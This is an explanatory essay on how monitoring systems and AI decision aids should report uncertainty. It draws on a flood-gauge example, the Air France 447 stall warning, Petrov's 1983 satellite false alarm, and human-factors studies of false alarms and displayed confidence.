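The IPCC's convention of leaving out the confidence level when it is high would be risky in an alarm message, because if the confidence line failed to print, a guess would look like a well-supported finding. When evidence is poor, a wide probability range is better than none, because the operator still has to act and will otherwise supply a number, perhaps without noticing.

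### Two messages about the river gauge

Suppose the monitor's software is a classifier with the labels "flood" and "normal". When the gauge reads 6.0 m, it might send this:

> FLOOD: 97%

The operator can't tell from this that the figure comes from one instrument, or that the system had no label for a broken sensor. The system got the 97% by comparing only its two labels, so it isn't the probability that the river is high. A monitor that rejects readings more than five standard deviations from its prediction would instead send nothing, and the operator would see the same blank screen as on a quiet night.

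A better message, using the numbers from the example, might be:

> There is about a 1 in 5 chance that the river at Mill Lane is high, which is above your 10% warning threshold. The sensor read 6.0 m at 18:40, after a smooth rise from 2.0 m at 18:00, but the model predicted 2.0 m. The highest level in the training data is 4.1 m, so the model's forecasts here should not be relied on until the cause is known. The system considered three explanations: a sensor fault (79%), a new kind of event (13%) and a sluice release (8%). These figures do not include unlisted causes. The fault rate comes from maintenance records, but the rate of new events is a rough guess. At the highest rate considered, the chance of high water would be 94%. Checking the camera takes 10 minutes. High water on camera would raise the chance to 93%, and normal water would lower it to 1%. A visit to the bank takes 40 minutes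 and would settle whether the river is high.

ICD 203 requires analysts to put the main point first, separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgments, assess plausible alternatives, and identify indicators that would change the judgment. These requirements apply directly to this message. Its second line contains only measurements and the model's prediction, so an operator who distrusts the probabilities can still use that line.

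The evidence line is there because the 21% depends on a guessed prior for a novel event. The whole range from 21% to 94% is above the threshold, so the operator can warn without first settling which prior is right.

How much the camera helps also depends on where in that range the starting probability falls. If the chance of high water is 94% before the camera is checked, a picture of normal water lowers it only to 46%, because the camera misses 5% of floods. The message therefore also lists the visit to the bank, since a check settles the matter only if its result would convince someone who started from either end of the range.

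ODNI also asks analysts to explain how a judgment differs from an earlier one. For the river, a follow-up could be short:

> Update, 18:50: the camera shows high water. The chance that the river is high has risen from 21% to 93%.

Without the earlier figure and the reason for the change, two messages ten minutes apart could look like a system contradicting itself.

The good message is much longer than the bad one, and an operator with forty alarms on screen may read only the first line. That line has to give the main probability and how it compares with the threshold. The system can show the rest on request.

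### Capping alerts when data quality falls

Designers sometimes tie the strength of an alert to the quality of the data. In a 2026 study of port traffic, Miller and Durlik capped alert strength when data quality fell. The idea is attractive because a system with stale or incomplete positions for several ships has weaker grounds for warning of a collision than one with complete data.

The argument works if data quality and danger are unrelated, but in many emergencies the danger degrades the data. Floods wash away gauges, storms cut power lines, and a fire can burn through the cable of the sensor that should detect it.

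Suppose that during heavy rain the chance of a serious flood in the next hour is 10%. The gauge's link fails in 30% of serious floods and in 1% of other rainy hours. If the link fails, the odds of a flood go from 1 : 9 to (1 × 30) : (9 × 1), or 30 : 9, which is a probability of 77%. The system has lost its only measurement of the river, but a cap that reduced the alert to "advisory" would weaken the warning just as a flood became much more likely.

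A designer can keep the benefit of the cap by applying it to specific claims. Without a gauge, the monitor should withdraw "the river is at 6.0 m" and any forecast of the peak, because it can't support them. It can support "contact lost during heavy rain, flood probability 77%", and the urgency of the alert should depend on that probability and on the harm a missed flood or a false alarm would cause. Calculating the probability requires an estimate of how often the sensor fails in emergencies, which is hard to obtain because emergencies are rare. Even a rough estimate is better than a simple cap, which treats failures and floods as independent.

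### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The crew had received many messages but no diagnosis, and one warning depended on data that the emergency made invalid.

According to the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the standby instrument soon showed a similar drop. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. The bad data therefore deprived the pilots of stall protection and reliable airspeed readings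 at the same time.

The crew learned that the speeds were wrong. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot who was not flying said, "we've lost the speeds". He then read out messages from the central warning display about the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law, both consequences of the faulty airspeed. The display could show seven lines, with an arrow to indicate that more messages were waiting.

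Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed readings. It began with set values of pitch and thrust that would keep the aircraft safe while the crew worked out which instrument to trust. The crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with that procedure. The pilot flying had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and slowed.

The BEA compared reports from seventeen similar events, which suggest that this crew was not solely to blame. Crews rarely followed the procedure, and some said the number of warnings made it hard to decide which procedure to use. They noticed the stall warning, but many tended to regard it as inconsistent with the situation. A message such as "airspeed unreliable: hold pitch and thrust" would have given the diagnosis in one line, although nobody can know whether this crew would have acted on it.

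Other displays changed as the data came and went. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that guide the pilot's inputs, disappeared and returned several times. For about ten seconds it was in a mode that targeted a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. On the right-hand display, an arrow predicts the speed ten seconds ahead. When the blocked probe cleared, the speed it measured jumped, just as it would have if the aircraft had accelerated. The BEA calculated that the arrow probably indicated an acceleration, possibly a large one, around the time the stall warning began, although the aircraft was losing speed.

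#### The warning that stopped

The stall warning had sounded twice, briefly, at the start. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, it began again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the pilot flying kept pulling the nose up. The captain returned to the cockpit near the end of that period. Within seconds, all the recorded speeds became invalid and the warning stopped. The aircraft was deep in a stall at about 35,000 feet, falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

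The warning stopped because the software treats the angle of attack as invalid when all three airspeed measurements are below 60 knots, and the stall warning can't operate without a valid angle. This rule is meant to prevent false warnings at very low speeds, when the airflow may be too weak to align the vanes that measure the angle. But a severe enough stall can itself reduce the measured speeds below 60 knots.

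About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid and the stall warning came back. Because the warning had been silent when the stall was at its worst, anyone who took it at face value would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The pilots' displays did not show the angle of attack, which could have resolved the contradiction.

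The silence can't explain the whole accident, since the crew had already failed to recover during 54 seconds of continuous warning. The Flight Safety Foundation suggests that they either thought the stall warnings were spurious or mistook the airframe's shaking for a sign of flying too fast. The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, including, according to Flying magazine, a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds.

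### "No danger" and "cannot tell"

In the Airbus, silence from the alarm could mean that the computers had checked the angle of attack and found it safe, or that they had no valid angle to check. Many monitors have the same ambiguity because designers think of an alarm as either on or off.

In the river example, the same rainy hour has a 10% chance of a serious flood. Suppose that a working gauge detects 95% of floods and never gives a false alarm. If the system is silent whenever it has not detected a flood, silence lowers the chance of a flood to 3.6%. That figure combines a 0.4% chance if the gauge is working and shows no flood with a 77% chance if the link has failed. An operator who hears only silence cannot tell which case applies, although the system has that information.

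A monitor should therefore report the state of its inputs alongside the result of its test.

| Inputs | Latest result | Two-position alarm | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | No danger | Silent | No danger at 18:40 |
| Valid | Danger | Sounds | Danger at 18:40 |
| Lost | No danger before the loss | Silent | Cannot tell since 18:40 |
| Lost | Danger before the loss | Stops | Danger at 18:40, cannot tell since |

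The last row covers the case of flight 447. A warning should clear only when valid data show that the danger has passed or when a person cancels it, not because the data behind it have become invalid.

If the system reported every unavailable measurement, pilots would learn to ignore the messages. An aircraft parked at the gate, for example, is always below 60 knots, so it would always display "stall warning unavailable". Designers can limit the message to times when the measurement ought to be available, such as when the aircraft is in the air. Similarly, a flood service would mark a gauge as out of service while technicians work on it.

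The operator also has to act on a report of "cannot tell", and the same warning threshold applies. After a lost link in heavy rain, the 77% chance of a flood is far above the 10% threshold, so the operator should warn people before anyone repairs the gauge. In a dry week, with a flood chance of 1 in 10,000 and the same failure rates, a lost link raises the chance only to 0.3%, and a technician can check the gauge in the morning.

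## How operators respond to stated uncertainty and false alarms

A message can give the right probability and still fail because the operator ignores or misreads it. Psychologists have tested people with unreliable alarms for decades, and newer experiments use AI systems that display their confidence. Few of these studies involve professional operators, and even fewer involve conditions that are new to the system.

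### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose a flood alarm is 99% accurate, meaning it sounds in 99% of hours with a serious flood and stays silent in 99% of hours without one. If 1 in 10,000 hours has a serious flood, 100 hours in a million will have one.

| | Hours | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| No flood | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

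Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, so about 99% of alarms are false, even though the alarm is right in 99% of all hours.

Psychologists call precision, the share of alarms that are real, the *positive predictive value*. Here it is just under 1%, and catching the one missed flood would barely change it. To make half the alarms real, the designer would have to cut false alarms from 1 quiet hour in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. If the designer instead added a second check that was equally accurate and failed independently, about half of the alarms it confirmed would be real. If floods came in 1 hour out of 10, the original alarm would have a positive predictive value of 92%.

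Experimenters can't run 10,000 trials to observe one event, so they make events common. In the two alarm experiments described in detail below, the event occurred in 30% and 50% of trials. The participants' alarms were therefore far more likely to be correct than those received by an operator who monitors for rare floods.

### False alarms and misses

People who receive many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk summarise the older evidence in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014). When fewer than half of the alarms were real, participants in one 1995 study responded late, and some in another ignored the alarms completely. In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, 43% of the alarms were real and people responded to about 70% of them.

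Alarms can affect both *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance*, which is attending to other work while it is silent. In theory, false alarms weaken only compliance and misses weaken only reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this theory on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. In 40 of the 80 trials, the gauge failed by leaving its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group of eight had no aid, and the other three groups each had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect. Another detected every failure but also gave 32 false alarms. The third gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

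The table shows how well each group detected failures. The measure d′ shows how far apart failures and normal trials were in the students' judgments, in standard deviations, so higher is better.

| Aid | d′ | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The two faulty aids were equally weak as evidence. An alarm from the second aid multiplied the odds of a failure by only 1.25, and silence from the third multiplied the odds of a normal gauge by the same factor. Yet students did worse with the aid that gave false alarms. Even when its alarm was real, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 seconds for the group whose aid never gave a false alarm. They probably checked the gauge first, since they rejected about two-thirds of the false alarms.

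False alarms also weakened reliance, contrary to the theory. Students with the second aid tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid, even when no alarm was sounding. They seem to have been watching the gauge when they could safely have left it to the aid. Misses had no measurable effect on compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, and that obvious errors damage trust in the whole aid.

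The students could read the gauge themselves, and they caught 95% of the failures that the third aid missed. A duty officer responsible for 500 rivers can't read every gauge, and each missed flood does its full damage, so these results don't mean that a flood service should prefer misses to false alarms.

### When an aid does more harm than good

Each faulty aid was right in 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. On average, the students who used them detected failures less well than the students with no aid. An unreliable aid can do harm because people keep attending to it when they would do better to ignore it. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon reviewed many such experiments and estimated that an aid is worse than no aid when its reliability is below about 70%.

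That figure is a poor guide for rare events. A flood alarm that never sounds is right in 99.99% of hours but misses every flood. The alarm in the first table is 99% reliable, far above the break-even point, but an operator who responded to every alarm would check about a hundred false alarms for each real flood. A designer should therefore state the share of alarms that are real and the share of events missed separately.

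### Graded alarms

One remedy is to show how likely each alarm is to be real. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a display that did this, which they called a likelihood alarm display. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal", and a simulated monitor showed them how likely a signal was. The display could improve how participants divided their attention and didn't necessarily add to their workload.

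Wiczorek and colleagues compared displays with different numbers of grades, using 44 master's students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did arithmetic while a monitor checked containers, 30% of which were faulty. When a container set off an alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair it, with no other information. After a practice session, the researchers told them how often each colour was right.

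| Display | Alert | Times shown | Share real | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two grades than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed didn't differ significantly between the displays.

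The students with one grade responded to about half of the alarms, but they would have done best to ignore them all, because they couldn't tell the real alarms from the false ones. A needless repair and a missed fault counted equally against them. Ignoring all 68 alarms would have produced about 29 errors, responding to 38 at random about 35, and responding to all of them about 39.

Equal penalties also made ignoring the yellow alerts the right choice. But an operator who warns the public at a 10% chance of high water should act on an alert that is real 18% of the time. The students with three grades ignored 33 of the 34 yellow alerts, and about six of those containers were faulty. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that the students treated yellow as if it were green. If so, a single alarm with a higher limit might have worked as well as three grades. A flood service that uses grades could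 attach an action to each one, such as "check the camera" for yellow, so that operators don't start to read the lowest grade as a sign that all is well.

### Displayed confidence

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change during the flight. Those who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, which suggests that the display helped them treat the aid's diagnosis as provisional.

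*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that better-placed trust in an AI doesn't always lead to better decisions. The team asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a prediction, each worker could keep it or use the AI's. Some workers also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people, and the team had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

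Workers who saw the AI's confidence used its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see it trusted the AI about equally in easy and hard cases. The display therefore helped workers judge when to trust the AI, but it didn't make the final predictions more accurate. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%.

The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both the workers and the AI. The workers were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, so when a low confidence score led them to distrust it, their own judgment was no more reliable. When its confidence was high, they usually agreed with it already. Some workers knew a person's marital status when the AI did not, but this made no clear difference, perhaps because withholding that information from the AI lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point.

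A flood officer may be able to make better use of a stated confidence than these workers could. If the monitor reports only 50% confidence that a gauge is faulty, the officer can check a camera or phone the maintenance crew. Zhang and colleagues expect confidence displays to help more when the person has information that the machine lacks, but their experiment didn't test this properly.

People can also fail to use good advice. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an automated aid gave participants a verdict and an estimate of its certainty. The aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 3, enough to be right about 93% of the time if half the trials contain a signal. Participants combined its advice with their own judgment so poorly that they performed close to the level of the least efficient strategies considered. Pairs of people working together were substantially more efficient.

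### Newer experiments with AI aids

This underuse of advice still appears in recent work. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They could have matched it by copying its answers, but they reached only 49.8% after seeing them. With explanations, accuracy was 48.8%, although participants became more confident. Each extra point of confidence in their own initial answers reduced their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. An officer who is already certain that a gauge is broken may be equally hard to persuade.

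Other results conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence was not a strong predictor of whether they switched to its answer. The effect of its confidence varied considerably with the quality of its explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but explaining its uncertainty made no difference to their confidence, which averaged 5.78 on a seven-point scale both with that explanation and with none.

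The way a system displays uncertainty also affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested three ways of showing a language model's uncertainty about its answer. Marking the uncertainty of individual tokens, which are words or parts of words, made people agree with the AI more. Giving one rating for the whole answer made them less sure of their own final answers. Rating each relation the answer asserted also made them less sure, and led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches.

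The drop in searching is the most worrying of these results for a monitor. A detailed breakdown of the chances of a fault, a flood and a sluice release could make an operator think the checking has already been done. The breakdown can't replace the camera, which provides evidence that wasn't used to calculate those chances.

According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's stated confidence influences whether people believe it is right, but that the accuracy they observe has a stronger effect on whether they accept its answers. An operator who has seen ten reports with 90% confidence turn out wrong will probably discount the next one, even after engineers have corrected the calibration.

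*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI was presented as more confident than it was. Exaggeration can help when people would otherwise give good advice too little weight. But if a monitor's model has failed, exaggerated confidence pushes the operator towards the wrong answer. An operator who discovers the exaggeration would also have reason to discount every later confidence figure.

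### Words, numbers and trust

People read the same probability word differently. In 1951 US intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Readers also tend to interpret words like "likely" and "unlikely" as closer to 50% than the writer intended. In a 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues, people in 24 countries did this when they read sentences from the IPCC's climate reports. Their interpretations were closer to the official meaning when the numerical range was printed beside the word. An operator is therefore less likely to misread "unlikely (21%)" than "unlikely" alone.

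Stating uncertainty can lower trust, and how much depends on how it is stated. In five experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues showed 5,780 people facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a verbal statement that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. The participants were members of the public reading about statistics, so the results are only indirect evidence about operators who receive a monitor's reports every day.

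*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedged wording from an AI lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without making them more accurate. If a monitor adds "this may be wrong" to every message, the operator cannot tell the doubtful reports from the sound ones. Attaching a numerical confidence to each claim at least lets the operator trust some claims more than others.

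### Tests outside the aid's experience

Many experiments, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, draw their test cases from the same source as the aid's training data. These experiments therefore show how people respond to ordinary uncertainty, but not how they respond when the aid is given a kind of case it wasn't trained on.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared familiar and out-of-distribution cases in large randomised experiments on three tasks. The tasks included predicting whether defendants would reoffend and what people did for a living, according to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). The 2021 study found a clear difference between the two kinds of case. Its researchers thought that a person and an AI together were more likely to beat the AI alone on unfamiliar cases, because the AI did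 worse on them. Interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful, but they may have reinforced people's biases and led to little improvement in performance.

That hope depends on people noticing when to stop trusting the AI. Chiang and Yin, whose work the 2022 paper also describes, found that people relied on the AI more outside its training distribution, where it performed worse. This is a reason for a monitor to display its warning about unfamiliar conditions beside the main probability, where the operator will see it. But predicting reoffending is very different from reading a flood gauge, and these experiments don't show whether such a warning would work.

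### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow, at the centre that checked satellite warnings of American missile launches. A screen displayed the word "launch", and the system soon reported five missiles. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the system gave the alert the "highest" level of reliability. Petrov correctly judged that it was a malfunction.

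He later gave several reasons. He expected a real attack to be massive, and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Radar operators told him they had registered nothing. He was also suspicious because the alert was so clear: it had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he wasn't sure a real target could have passed them all under the circumstances. Even so, he put his confidence at "only 50/50" in an Associated Press interview printed in the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

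The small number of missiles was good evidence of a false alarm, provided he was right about how a war would begin. The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence, because in the first minutes the radars would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which would give Soviet leaders at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. The later launch reports added little evidence of an attack, since they came from the same satellite as the first.

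Forden and colleagues think the satellite detected sunlight reflected from high clouds over a missile field in Montana. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, clouds and satellite could line up to produce such a reflection. They present this as a guess, while the Associated Press reports it as the established cause. If they are right, the signal was strong but came from a source the designers hadn't expected. The Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its command system only that year, so operators had little experience of what could cause false alarms. A high reliability rating in such a case shows only that the signal passed the checks built into the system.

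The accounts disagree about what Petrov did next. According to the BBC article, he decided not to report the alert to his superiors, but also telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. According to the Associated Press, he told his commander that the information was false. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have reached the General Staff automatically. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would in any case have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. It is therefore unclear how much depended on Petrov's decision.

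Petrov's success doesn't show that officers should override such alarms. People retell his story because he was right. If a hundred officers each dismissed an alarm that had an even chance of being real, about fifty would be dismissing a real attack. A rule of ignoring every alarm would also have a perfect record so far, because no such attack has happened, but that record is no evidence of how the rule would perform during an attack.

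Base rates support him better than his own estimate does. Even in a tense year, a surprise attack was very unlikely in any given hour, and a false alarm from a new warning system could easily be more likely. But this is a reason to require independent confirmation of every alarm, no matter who is on duty.

In 1979, somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet attack into a computer at the Cheyenne Mountain command centre. Forden and colleagues describe how missile crews received a warning and prepared to launch. American procedure already required leaders to check the raw satellite data before deciding, and none of the satellites showed a launch. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began dedicating a satellite over the Atlantic, in a different orbit, to watching the same American missile fields. It would view them from another angle, so a reflection that caused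 a false alarm on one satellite would be unlikely to cause one on both.
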